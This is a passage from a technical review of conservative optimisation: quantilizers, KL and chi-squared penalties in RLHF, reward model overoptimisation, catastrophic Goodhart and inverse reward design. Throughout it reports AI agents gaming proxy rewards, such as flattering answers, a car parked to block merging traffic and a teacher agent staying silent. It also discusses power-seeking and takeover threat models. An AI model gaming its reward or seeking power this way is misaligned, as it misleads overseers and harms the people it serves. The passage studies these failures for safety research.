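Q-learning observed a reward of about 0.92 in every case because it spent almost all its time on the corrupt tile. An even choice among the high-reward tiles would earn 0.60 with two goal tiles and 0.72 with four, and the quantilizer came close to both figures. With a single goal tile, an even choice would earn 0.45, but the quantilizer did far worse at two of the three thresholds. Results varied widely between runs because an agent that happened to settle on the corrupt tile earned almost nothing. The quantilizer makes this failure less common but does not make it less severe.

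Everitt and colleagues expected quantilization to work well in a boat-racing game where a learning agent had learned to circle in a lagoon instead of finishing the race. Circling scored only about 20% more than winning, so a quantilizer could give up about 20% of the observed reward and choose from many policies that win.

Carey used three tasks to test quantilizers that learned from human demonstrations. Reinforcement-learning agents exploited the proxy reward in all three. In the first task, a car between two hills had to reach a finish line, but the proxy rewarded being far to the right, so the car stayed on the right-hand hill. In the second, a one-legged robot had to hop forward, but the proxy rewarded leaning forward, so the robot leaned until it fell over. In the third, the agent played pinball for points and was not supposed to trap the ball between two bumpers, but it did.

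The quantilizers imitated only the demonstrations with the best proxy scores. They earned more true reward than the reinforcement-learning agents in all three tasks, but pure imitation did somewhat better than quantilizing in the car and pinball tasks. Quantilizing helped substantially only with the hopping robot, at q = 0.01, which left about 38 of its 3,835 demonstrations. This is surprising because the theoretical guarantee applied only to pinball. The agents only approximated true quantilizers, since they had a sample of human play instead of the full base distribution. The experiments support quantilizing over unrestricted optimisation much more strongly than they support it over copying people.

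### Do quantilizers still seek power?

Settling for a good outcome instead of the best one does not necessarily remove the incentive to gain power, which Turner saw as the main route to catastrophe. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) illustrates the incentive with the video game Pac-Man. The player can go left and die immediately, or go right and end up with either a cherry or an apple. Suppose the three outcomes have utilities of 10, 5 and 0 in some order. Death has the highest utility in two of the six possible orders, and one of the fruits has it in the other four, so a maximiser stays alive in twice as many cases as it dies.

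The argument applies even to agents that don't maximise. Turner and Tadepalli call a decision rule *retargetable* from one set of outcomes to another if rearranging its settings, such as the utilities, can switch its choice from the first set to the second. If every setting that favours death can be rearranged in n distinct ways to favour survival, at least n times as many settings favour survival. Turner and Tadepalli call surviving a form of power-seeking because it leaves more outcomes open. A rule that chose death whatever its settings would not be retargetable.

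*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) analyses decision rules including quantilizers, with a base distribution that gives every outcome the same probability. Suppose there are 100 possible outcomes, and the agent is switched off in only one of them. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 picks at random from the ten outcomes with the highest utility. Being switched off is among those ten in only a tenth of the possible utility rankings, and even then the agent chooses it only a tenth of the time. A satisficer that picks at random among ten acceptable outcomes behaves the same way.

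This does not contradict Taylor's bound, which compares the quantilizer with its base distribution. An agent that chose evenly among the 100 outcomes would already stay on 99% of the time. The bound is therefore 99% times 1/q, or 990%, which is no limit because a probability can't exceed 100%.

The result changes if the base distribution consists of human actions and only one in a million is an attempt to take over. With q = 0.01, the quantilizer has at most a one in ten thousand chance of attempting a takeover, whatever its proxy reward. No rearrangement of the utilities can make an attempt more likely than not, so the rule is not retargetable towards takeovers in Turner and Tadepalli's sense. It could be retargetable in this way only if q were below two in a million.

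The counting argument also gives equal weight to every rearrangement of the utilities, but designers don't choose goals at random. Turner and Tadepalli add that a trained agent may not pursue the reward function it was trained on. Their theorem therefore doesn't give the probability that a particular system will seek power.

A quantilizer with a human base distribution can still seek power in the ways people routinely do. If 5% of the plans people write for a research project involve acquiring far more money and computing power than the project needs, and these plans score highest, a quantilizer with q = 0.05 will acquire the extra resources every time.

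## Does staying close to familiar behaviour keep a proxy reward trustworthy?

Language model developers routinely use a method related to quantilizing. They train a model to earn a high proxy reward, but subtract a penalty for its KL divergence from a reference policy.

### How the penalty works

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Developers first train a language model to imitate good answers that people have written, and this model becomes the reference policy, π₀. People then compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and a reward model learns to predict their choices. In the standard version, if one answer scores 2 points more than another, people should prefer it with a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻²), or 88%. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts a copy of the reference policy to maximise

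E[U] − β · D_KL(π ‖ π₀).

Here π is the policy in training, U is the reward model's score, and β is the weight on the penalty.

A reward model always has some errors, because its data are limited and the people who supply them have biases. The penalty is a form of conservative optimisation. According to *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024), its main purpose is to keep the policy close to the kind of answers the reward model learned from, where the model's errors should be small.

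The policy that maximises this objective multiplies the reference probability of each answer by e^(U/β), then rescales the results so they add up to 1. Suppose the reference policy gives plain answers 90% of the time, careful answers 9.9% of the time and flattering answers 0.1% of the time. The reward model scores them 0, 1 and 3, but their true rewards are 0, 1 and −1.

| Weight β | Plain | Careful | Flattering | KL divergence | Proxy reward | True reward |
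|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (reference policy) | 90% | 9.9% | 0.1% | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 75.7% | 22.6% | 1.7% | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.21 |
| 0.5 | 44.2% | 35.9% | 19.8% | 1.20 | 0.95 | 0.16 |
| 0.25 | 0.5% | 3.2% | 96.3% | 6.55 | 2.92 | −0.93 |

With β = 1, the true reward doubles, mainly because careful answers become more common. As β falls further, most answers become flattering. The proxy reward keeps rising, so a developer who watched only the proxy would see no reason to stop. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 would flatter at most 10% of the time, however high flattery scored. The KL penalty sets no such limit, and at β = 0.25 flattery becomes 963 times as common.

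### Where the true reward peaks

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this rise and fall in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human ratings at every stage of training would have cost too much, so the score from a reward model with 6 billion parameters (the numbers a network adjusts as it learns) stood in for the true reward. They called this score the "gold" reward. They used the model to compare the answers in 100,000 pairs, and trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of those comparisons. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and recorded how the gold reward changed.

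They optimised with reinforcement learning, mostly without a KL penalty, and with *best-of-n sampling*, in which the model writes n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The KL divergence of best-of-n sampling is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 5.9 nats (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms) for 1,000 answers and 10 nats for 60,000. The method resembles a quantilizer with q = 1/n, since no answer can become more than n times as likely as before.

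Write d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and set the gold reward of that policy to zero. The measurements then fitted two curves:

- best-of-n: gold reward = d · (a − b · d)
- reinforcement learning: gold reward = d · (a − b · log d)

The coefficients a and b depend on the proxy. The first curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and the second at d = e^(a/b − 1). For example, if a is 1 and b is 0.25, best-of-n sampling does best at d = 2, a KL divergence of 4 nats, which takes about 150 answers. At 16 nats, the improvement is gone. In general, the gold reward returns to its starting value at 4 times the KL divergence at the peak for best-of-n sampling, and at about 7.4 times for reinforcement learning.

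Gao and his co-authors chose the form of the best-of-n curve using data on up to 1,000 answers, and the curve then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger proxy reward models had a smaller b, so the gold reward peaked later and higher. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Increasing the size of the language model itself from 1.2 to 6 billion parameters hardly moved the peak.

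"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" attributes the a term partly to regressional Goodhart and the b term mostly to extremal Goodhart, because independent, normally distributed noise alone would not have made the gold reward fall.

Changing the weight of the KL penalty didn't change the gold reward the policy achieved at a given distance from where it started. The penalty only limited how far the policy moved, as stopping the training early would. The researchers warned that this result might depend on their training settings. They also found that reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling for the same improvement, so a safe limit for one method may be wrong for another.

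The gold reward was also another model's score, so the experiment does not measure any difference between that score and what people want, such as when a rater chooses an answer that merely looks right.

The same pattern appears in some later methods that train the language model directly on people's comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits these methods, with GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold reward. A correction for answer length did not remove the overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

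Gao and his co-authors had found no clean rule for how the peak depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. Their model limits the average gain in gold reward over the reference policy to

σ · √(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM))).

Here σ is the standard deviation of the gold reward, K is the permitted KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all possible answers that would suit a given prompt. The bound combines two limits:

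- If rewards are normally distributed, a policy that moves K nats can raise its average reward by at most σ√(2K).
- M comparisons cover at most 2M answers, and about 2pM of these suit any one prompt. The data contain no information about the rest, so the policy can do no better than to pick the best of those 2pM. The expected maximum of N normal draws is at most about σ√(2 log N) above average.

If there are 300,000 comparisons and one answer in a thousand suits a given prompt, the second limit equals the first at 6.4 nats, where the largest possible gain is 3.6 standard deviations. Ten times as many comparisons would justify only 2.3 more nats and raise the largest gain by about a sixth. More data therefore makes it safe to optimise only slightly harder.

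Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They took 1,000 prompts from a public collection, sampled 600 answers to each, and paired these to make up to 300,000 comparisons. Gains proportional to √min(log M, K) explained 97% to 99% of the variation, and the rule held with noisy preferences and with either method of optimisation. The fit is impressive because the rewards of real answers are not independent, although the theory assumes they are, as does the first theorem of Marklund and colleagues. But the bound levels off as K grows, whereas Gao's curves fall. The bound describes the best possible use of the data, so it cannot predict how much harm a policy does once it has been optimised too far. Both results favour moderate optimisation, as Goldilocks' Law does, but these measurements also estimate how much optimisation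 is moderate.

### When a tiny divergence allows a huge error

The curves describe typical reward models. A KL limit can fail much more badly if the proxy sometimes makes enormous errors.

Suppose a faulty reward model gives a certain answer a score of 10,000, although it is no better than average. The reference policy writes this answer once in a million times. If the trained policy writes it 1% of the time and otherwise behaves as before, the KL divergence is

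0.01 · log(0.01/0.000001) + 0.99 · log(0.99/0.999999) ≈ 0.08 nats.

The average proxy reward rises by about 100 without any rise in the true reward. Even if β were 100, the penalty would be only about 8. The divergence is far below the level at which Gao's language models began to go wrong, so a developer who monitored it would see nothing unusual. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 could write the answer at most one time in 10,000, which would raise the average proxy reward by at most 1.

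Kwa and colleagues show the general conditions under which such policies exist. They call a distribution *heavy-tailed* if the probability of a value above t falls more slowly than any exponential as t grows. In a *light-tailed* distribution, such as the normal, that probability falls at least as fast as some exponential.

The proof raises the combined probability of all answers that score above t to c/t. These answers score more than t, so the average proxy reward rises by roughly c or more. The table gives the KL divergence for c = 10. One column is for a heavy-tailed original distribution, where the probability of a score above t is 1/t³, and the other is for a light-tailed one, where it is e⁻ᵗ.

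| Threshold t | New probability of a score above t | KL divergence, heavy tail | KL divergence, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

With the heavy tail, the policy can get the same gain with less and less KL divergence by using rarer and more extreme answers. The gain always requires about 10 nats with the light tail, because extreme scores are so rare.

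If the proxy is heavy-tailed and the true reward is light-tailed, a policy can have an arbitrarily high proxy reward, almost no KL divergence from the reference policy, and a true reward no better than the reference policy's. Kwa and colleagues call this *catastrophic Goodhart*. The word "catastrophic" is a little misleading, since the theorem shows that optimisation can achieve nothing, not that it causes a disaster. But the answers with enormous proxy scores could be harmful, and a policy that gave one of them 1% of the time would be dangerous.

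The theorem proves that such policies exist, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues think training is more likely to find them when developers adjust β to hold the KL divergence at a fixed target, as some do. A policy at the target can still raise its proxy reward by replacing each faulty answer with an equally rare one that scores higher. At that point it may gain more by lowering the quality of its ordinary answers than by making the faulty ones less frequent.

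If the error and the true reward are independent and both light-tailed, and the true reward has no upper limit, then the best policy's true reward grows without limit as the penalty weight β falls towards zero. A weaker penalty would then be better, and overoptimisation would never occur.

Independence is a strong condition, though. Suppose the true reward is normal with a standard deviation of 1. The proxy has an error with a standard deviation of 2 when the true reward is between −1 and 1, and is exact otherwise. The error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of true reward. But very high proxy scores now come almost entirely from mediocre answers with large errors. However strictly a developer selects for a high proxy score, the true reward approaches a limit of 1. (Kwa and colleagues, whose example this is, give the limit as 0, but selection favours the top of the range from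 −1 to 1.)

### Which kind of error do real reward models have?

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and another, Starling, with 7 billion. They used both to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens (the word fragments that language models process), and also used Starling to score 16,000 texts from a chat model. The scores looked roughly normally distributed, and therefore light-tailed, except for Starling's scores on random tokens, which were ambiguous.

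Random samples rarely contain extreme scores, so the researchers also searched for token sequences that Starling would score as highly as possible. The best one scored 2.24, while the chat model's average was 0.33. The chat model would almost never write that sequence, so a policy that used it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats, yet it would gain only about 0.02 in average reward. By comparison, the faulty answer in the example above gained 100 with a KL divergence of 0.08 nats.

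These results are moderately good evidence against catastrophic Goodhart in the two models, but the search covered a tiny part of more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences, and a light-tailed score is evidence of light-tailed errors, not proof. Other sources of reward, such as financial returns, may be heavy-tailed, so catastrophic Goodhart could affect an agent that earns reward from trading. Its developers could prevent extreme scores by limiting the reward to a fixed range, but the agent would then have no reason to prefer a large loss to a huge one.

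Light-tailed, independent errors also fail to explain Gao's results, because they would not have made the gold reward fall. Kwa and colleagues think the errors were probably not independent, and that the features a proxy overrates tend to make answers worse. OpenAI's reward models may instead have had heavier tails than the open ones. Either way, the KL penalty cannot be the only reason RLHF has worked as well as it has.

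### Defining a proxy by its correlation

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines an *r-correlated proxy* as a reward whose correlation with the true reward is r > 0 across the states and actions the reference policy visits. The two rewards can differ by any amount in situations the reference policy never reaches.

Under this definition, *reward hacking* occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy. A policy that only slightly increases true reward is therefore not hacking. The definition also doesn't treat the negative of the true reward as a proxy.

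One example is a traffic simulator in which an AI controls a few cars among human drivers. The true reward is a short average commute, and the proxy is a high average speed. When people drive normally, higher average speeds go with shorter commutes. An AI that maximised average speed parked a car on a motorway slip road, so motorway traffic never had to slow down for merging cars. Average speed rose, but the drivers stuck behind the parked car never finished their commutes.

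Laidlaw and colleagues then prove a lower bound on the true reward. Let G be the policy's gain in true reward over the reference policy, in standard deviations of the true reward. Let G̃ be its gain in proxy reward, in standard deviations of the proxy. Both standard deviations describe variation under the reference policy. Then

G ≥ (1/r) · ( G̃ − √((1 − r²) · χ²) ).

The *chi-squared divergence*, χ², is another measure of how far the new policy μ departs from the reference policy μ₀:

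χ² = Σ μ(x)² / μ₀(x) − 1,

where x ranges over combinations of state and action, and μ(x) is the share of its time that the policy spends on x. The proof has three steps:

1. Rescale both rewards to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the reference policy. Subtract r times the true reward from the proxy. What is left is the part of the proxy that the true reward doesn't account for, and its variance is 1 − r².
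2. Under the reference policy, this leftover part averages 0. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, moving to the new policy can raise its average by at most √((1 − r²) · χ²).
3. Any proxy gain beyond that amount must come from the true reward, which gives the bound.

This suggests that designers should maximise the proxy reward minus λ√χ², where λ = σ√(1 − r²), σ is the proxy's standard deviation and r is its correlation with the true reward. The penalty is zero when the correlation is perfect and grows as the correlation weakens.

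Chi-squared divergence increases much more than KL divergence when a rare answer becomes more likely. For the answer that went from one in a million to 1%, χ² is about 100 (the main term is 0.01²/0.000001), while KL divergence is 0.08. Suppose that for all other answers the proxy equals the true reward, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that the faulty answer has a true reward of 0. That one extreme answer raises the proxy's standard deviation to about 10 and lowers the correlation to about 0.10. The formula then gives a λ of about 10. Since √χ² is also about 10, the penalty is about 100, which cancels the gain in proxy reward.

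The guarantee depends on the correlation r across everything the reference policy might do, including events too rare to appear in a record. In the example, designers could estimate r by judging the true reward of a sample of familiar behaviour, but a sample of 10,000 answers has a 99% chance of missing the faulty one. If it does, they would measure a correlation of 1, set λ to zero and have no protection. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that a learned reward has a correlation of at least 1 − ε with the true reward if its mean squared error is at most a fraction ε of the true reward's variance. But the error on the data that designers have may be far smaller than the error over all familiar behaviour.

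The bound also doesn't guarantee an improvement. In some cases, some policy would raise both rewards, but no policy makes the right-hand side of the bound positive. The method would then leave the reference policy unchanged, which is safe but not useful.

### States as well as actions

The second change that Laidlaw and colleagues propose is for the penalty to compare how often two policies reach each state and take each action there, as their bound does. This frequency is called the *occupancy measure*. The penalty in RLHF instead compares the actions that the two policies would take in the same state.

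Comparing policies by their actions can give a different result from comparing them by the states they lead to, and this matters when small changes accumulate. In a simulation of diabetes care, the AI decides how much insulin to give, and the proxy puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. A policy that gives slightly less each time takes nearly the same actions as the reference policy, but the patient's blood sugar drifts far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that no penalty of the usual kind on actions alone can guarantee an improvement. The two comparisons are equivalent for a language model that answers single prompts, but the researchers expect them to diverge for models that hold long conversations or use tools.

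They tested the penalties in the traffic and diabetes simulators, a pandemic simulator whose proxy left out the political cost of lockdowns, and a gridworld in which a robot could stand under a sprinkler and see every tomato as watered. The fifth test was RLHF, with a 70-million-parameter reward model as the proxy and an 8-billion-parameter one as the true reward. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, and higher is better.

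| Policy | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Diabetes (thousands) | Tomatoes | RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 | 16.37 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 | 9.16 |
| KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 6.33 | 16.81 |
| Chi-squared penalty on states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 | 16.94 |
| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | 8.54 | not tested |

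Without a penalty, every policy did much worse than the reference policy. The usual KL penalty prevented most of this harm, but in the pandemic and diabetes simulators the policy performed about as well as it had at the start. The chi-squared penalty improved on the reference policy in all five tests, and in the diabetes simulator it came close to the result of training on the true reward. Most of this advantage came from comparing states. In the pandemic simulator, a KL penalty on states alone did better than the chi-squared penalty, scoring −10.24.

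In RLHF, the chi-squared penalty's median advantage over the KL penalty was smaller, but its advantage in reliability was clearer. Policies trained with chi-squared beat the reference policy at five of the nine penalty weights tested, compared with two for KL. At the best weight for each penalty, GPT-4o-mini preferred the trained policy's answers to the reference policy's a median of 52.8% of the time for chi-squared and 51.5% for KL. The worst chi-squared run scored 52.0%, while the worst of the five KL runs scored 11.9%.

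These numbers come from the weight that gave the highest true reward in each test, but designers of a real system could not choose the weight that way. The formula for λ was meant to solve this problem, but the experiments don't confirm that it does. In three of the four simulators, the best weight for the penalty in the table was 0.2σ, which the formula recommends only if the correlation is 0.98. If the correlations were lower, the best results came from a weaker penalty than the guarantee requires.

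### When the reference policy is an imitation

All these penalties measure distance from a reference policy that developers can compute. But developers usually trust something else, such as the people whose behaviour that policy learned to imitate. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) show in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that an AI can stay close to the imitation without staying close to the people.

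Suppose people never take a dangerous action, but their imitator gives it a probability of 1% because it has too little data to rule the action out. The imitator is still good, since the KL divergence from the people to it is only 0.01. If the trained agent matches the imitator, it also takes the action 1% of the time, so its divergence from the imitator is zero even though its divergence from the people is infinite. The chi-squared penalty fails in the same way, since it is also zero when the agent matches the imitator.

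In this example the agent only copies the imitator's mistake, but an optimiser will search for mistakes that raise its reward. The main theorem of Cohen and colleagues concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator, which considers every computer program that might describe how people behave. Each program's initial weight halves with every additional bit of length, and the imitator then updates these weights based on what people do.

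For every program that describes people well, there is a slightly longer one that adds "but if event E happens, maximise the proxy reward from then on". If E has never happened, both programs have made identical predictions, so data on past behaviour hasn't changed their relative weight. If the addition takes 20 bits, the imitator gives the altered programs about a millionth of the weight of the originals. When E occurs, the agent can start maximising its reward while adding only about 20 bits, or 14 nats, to its KL divergence from the imitator. This total doesn't grow however long the agent lives, because it then behaves exactly as the altered programs predict.

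More data helps very little, because the agent only needs some simple event that has not happened before, and Cohen and colleagues prove that such events run out extremely slowly. They compare this to self-driving cars, which still encounter new road conditions after enormous amounts of training.

No real language model is an ideal Bayesian imitator, so an experiment tested for a similar effect in the language model Mixtral. An agent wrote a teacher's lines in a conversation, and Mixtral wrote the student's. The agent's reward, from 0 to 1, was how positive the student's replies sounded. Mixtral was also the reference policy, and a fixed KL budget of 10 or 20 nats limited how far the agent could diverge from it over the whole 256-token conversation.

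With 20 nats of KL divergence, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then also said nothing, which counted as neutral and earned a reward of 0.5 each time. Most of the divergence came from the first few silences, since Mixtral was likely to continue the pattern once it had begun. With 10 nats, the agent was silent less consistently. GPT-3.5 compared the conversations and judged the original model a better teacher than the 20-nat agent 89% of the time, and better than the 10-nat agent 85% of the time.

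A budget of 10 nats averages only about 0.04 nats per token, but it is enough for an agent to always do something that Mixtral would do once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would stay silent like this, so the agent was probably further from real teachers than from Mixtral. When conversations were longer but the total budget was the same, the 20-nat agent was silent a larger share of the time. Cohen and colleagues conclude that developers should consider the total divergence instead of the average per token.

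The experiment supports the theory's claim that an optimiser can push an imitator into simple behaviour that people would rarely show. It does not confirm that policies with nearly the highest possible reward are simple enough for this to happen in general. The behaviour in the experiment, a teacher staying silent, is also very different from an agent escaping human control.

Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious imitator as the reference policy. It keeps several plausible models of the people it imitates and assigns each action the lowest probability found in any of them. Suppose three models of a driver put the chance of braking at 70%, 60% and 80%, and the chance of swerving at 30%, 40% and 20%. The imitator brakes with probability 60%, swerves with probability 20%, and asks a person for help the other 20% of the time. If one of the models is correct, the imitator never assigns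 an action a higher probability than the people do. An agent within a given KL divergence of the imitator is then at least as close to the people, and cannot do anything they would never do.

The requests for help become rarer as the imitator learns, but nobody knows a practical way to build such an imitator. Several separately trained neural networks might approximate the set of plausible models. Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to recommend this approach where a catastrophe is possible, because all the networks might assign some probability to an action that a person would never take.

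## Can an AI learn the unstated objectives, or notice when a correlation may have failed?

Impact penalties and conservative optimisers do not find out what the unstated objectives are, which is why Armstrong preferred an AI that could deduce them from what people do. The standard technique is *inverse reinforcement learning*, which starts from behaviour and works backwards to a reward that would explain it. The reward usually has the form

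R(s, a) = α · Φ(s, a),

where Φ is a list of measured features, such as minutes taken and harsh braking, and α is a list of weights. Armstrong suggests fixing the weights that designers have stated and using human behaviour to fill in the rest.

A common model of human choice assumes that people choose each option with a probability proportional to e raised to the power of its reward. Suppose a driver can take a rough drive of 30 minutes or a smooth one of 35, and takes the smooth one 90% of the time. If each minute reduces the reward by 1 point, the smoothness must add 5 + ln 9, or about 7.2 points. An AI using this model can therefore infer how much comfort matters to the driver, although nobody stated it.

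### What a record of good behaviour leaves out

Armstrong saw two obstacles. The first is that successful examples share features that nobody wants. Every successful drive in a petrol car emits carbon dioxide, so an AI that looks for what successes have in common may conclude that people want more carbon dioxide. The choice model above avoids this mistake if both drives emit the same amount, because the emissions cancel out. But if the smooth drive takes a longer road and burns more fuel, the 7.2 points could be for the comfort or for the carbon dioxide.

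His remedy is to add examples of bad drives. Carbon dioxide also rises on a drive that ends in a crash, so it can't be what makes a drive good. The designers also have to convey how bad the examples are. A driver who crashed made a mistake but was not trying to kill anyone. If an AI took the crash for the worst possible behaviour, it might also learn to avoid the sensible things the driver did.

The other obstacle is that some objectives never vary. If the passengers survive on every drive the driver considers, survival adds the same amount to the value of each option and cancels out. A weight of zero on survival then leads to the same choices as a weight of a million, so the AI could not tell which is right however many safe drives it observed.

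The AI could ask people about objectives it suspects they have. Armstrong expected this to work for simple ones, such as keeping hearts beating, but not for complicated ones, such as health and well-being. He preferred examples from very different environments. People could act in new situations they or the AI had chosen, or describe what they would do in imaginary ones. These examples would reveal more, but only about situations somebody had thought of. People also don't always do what they say they would.

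Human behaviour also contains errors and biases, which the AI may mistake for preferences. Many algorithms select rewards with few non-zero weights, which would remove some of these. Armstrong preferred to keep more weights, since recognising too few objectives is the original problem. He argued that people will probably have ruled out the worst biases explicitly, and that keeping a minor one does less harm than losing something people value. That seems right for biases, but a longer list of objectives is also more likely to include accidental ones like carbon dioxide.

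### What the state of a room reveals

The passengers' survival cancels out only if every option keeps them alive. If an AI knows that driving through a red light would have been faster and might have killed someone, then drivers who stop give evidence that they care about people's safety. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) applies this reasoning to places where nobody recorded what people did. People have usually arranged their home to suit themselves before a robot arrives, so the state of the home is evidence of what they want.

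Suppose Alice has crossed a room 20 times without breaking the vase in the middle. If she didn't care about the vase, she would have had a one in four chance of breaking it on each crossing, and it would have survived all 20 only 0.3% of the time. If it would almost certainly have survived had she been careful, an unbroken vase is over 300 times as likely if Alice cares about it as if she doesn't.

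The algorithm, *Reward Learning by Simulating the Past* or RLSP, does this for all possible weights θ at once. It calculates

p(s₀ | θ) = Σ p(past, s₀ | θ),

where s₀ is the state the robot finds and the sum runs over every past that could have led to it. RLSP looks for the weights that make s₀ most likely, also taking into account which weights were plausible beforehand, and adds the resulting reward to a multiple of the stated one. Other signs of human choice work in the same way. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) gives the example of an untrodden carpet beside a paved path, and AIhub's *Learning what to do by simulating the past* (2021) that of a house of cards, which nobody would have built without caring about it.

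Shah and colleagues compared RLSP in small gridworlds with an agent that follows the stated reward, one penalised for any change to the starting state's features, and one with a relative reachability penalty. The table gives the results when the robot knew where Alice had started. "Partly" means that the agent succeeded only with a small penalty.

| What the robot should do | Stated reward only | Penalty for any change | Relative reachability | RLSP |
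|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid a vase on the way to a door | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Avoid a moving toy train | no | no | yes | yes |
| Collect apples (unstated) | no | no | no | yes |
| Keep a train running (stated) | yes | partly | partly | yes |
| Keep a train running (unstated) | no | no | no | yes |
| Avoid a vase that Alice never came near | no | yes | yes | no |

The agent penalised for any change immediately broke the toy train to keep it in one place. RLSP did better because it inferred which changes mattered. In the test where the unstated goal was to keep the train running, one of the two batteries was missing and the train still worked, so RLSP inferred that Alice wanted it to run. It also inferred that she disliked having batteries, since someone who wanted to get rid of them would also have left a working train and a missing battery.

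The last row bears on untested correlations. Alice's route never passed the distant vase, so it would have survived whether or not she cared about it. RLSP gave broken vases a weight near zero, and the robot walked through the vase. When the robot did not know where Alice had started, it considered starting points from which she would have had to avoid the vase, and so it protected the vase. Shah and colleagues note that this uncertainty improved the result, but the improvement came from inferring that Alice might have avoided the vase on purpose, when she had never needed to.

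The method can therefore detect a preference that nobody recorded, as long as people could easily have acted against it. Shah and colleagues give the preference for oxygen in the atmosphere as an example of one it would miss. People need the oxygen, but it is there regardless of what they do, so the method can't infer from its presence that they want it. This limitation matters little for a household robot but a great deal for a powerful AI, which could disturb many things that people have never been able to affect.

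RLSP also assumes that the robot knows how its world works, which features to consider and how long Alice has been acting. If the robot overestimates that time, it still learns what not to break, but it concludes that she hardly wanted apples, because she picked only two. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) replaced the hand-made features and world model with learned ones. Its algorithm reproduced a skill in a physics simulator from a single state produced by an agent that had mastered the skill. Learning these components makes the method more practical, but does not provide evidence about things that people could not have changed.

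### Treating the stated reward as evidence

Writing a reward function is also human behaviour, and designers do it with particular situations in mind. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) uses the stated reward as evidence only of what the designer wants in those situations. In the paper's example, a designer wants a robot to reach a target quickly, preferably on dirt paths rather than grass. She never considers lava, but the robot later encounters some.

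They assume that a designer is more likely to write a proxy if it leads to good behaviour in the training environment. If w̃ stands for the proxy's weights and w\* for the true ones, then

P(w̃ | w\*) ∝ exp( β · w\* · φ̃ ).

Here φ̃ is the list of features the robot would accumulate on average in training if it optimised the proxy, such as steps on grass. β expresses how good the designer is at writing rewards. Bayes' rule turns this round to give the probability of each possible true reward:

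P(w\* | w̃) ∝ P(w\*) · exp( β · w\* · φ̃ ) / Z(w\*).

Z(w\*) is the sum of the same exponential over every proxy the designer might have written. Dividing by it prevents a reward from seeming likely just because it scores every behaviour highly.

The training environment has no lava, so the lava entry in φ̃ is zero for every proxy, and the weight on lava drops out of the calculation. The value of the passengers' survival cancelled out in the same way. An ordinary agent would use whatever weight the proxy happens to give lava. With inverse reward design, the robot considers all the weights that seemed possible before training, so it can measure what it has not learned.

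Uncertainty alone does not make the robot careful. Suppose each step costs 1 point, a dirt route takes 8 steps, and a shorter route takes 4 steps, one of them on lava. Crossing the lava might add 20 points, change nothing or subtract 20 points, with equal probability. The shorter route has an expected reward of −4, against −8 for the dirt route, so a robot that maximises expected reward crosses the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the robot plan for the worst reward in a sample of plausible ones. The shorter route then scores −24, so the robot takes the dirt route.

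"Inverse Reward Design" also tests a case where a correlation fails. Two sensors agree about every square in the training environment, so a proxy based on either one leads to the same behaviour. In the test environment, one sensor classifies lava as the target and the other classifies it as grass. A robot that takes its proxy literally may head for the lava. A robot using the paper's method cannot tell which sensor the designer should have used, so it goes to a square that both identify as the target.

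This is the clearest example of an AI noticing that a correlation may have failed. In the training data, each sensor would have correlated perfectly with the true reward. The robot became cautious only because the sensors disagreed in the new environment, which could not have happened with just one sensor. A designer who wants this protection has to give the robot several measures that could disagree, even if they seem redundant at the time.

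Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used maps of 70% dirt and 30% grass for training and maps with 5% lava for testing, and counted the runs in which the robot entered lava. The robot using inverse reward design reliably avoided lava when it had a separate indicator for each kind of terrain. The method also helped when the robot received each square as a list of 50 numbers and the designer fitted a reward to 1,000 samples of dirt, grass and target squares. Both this robot and the one that took its reward literally did worse when a classifier first labelled every square as dirt, grass or target. A lava square labelled "target" no longer looks new, so the classifier had removed much of the evidence that the robot needed.

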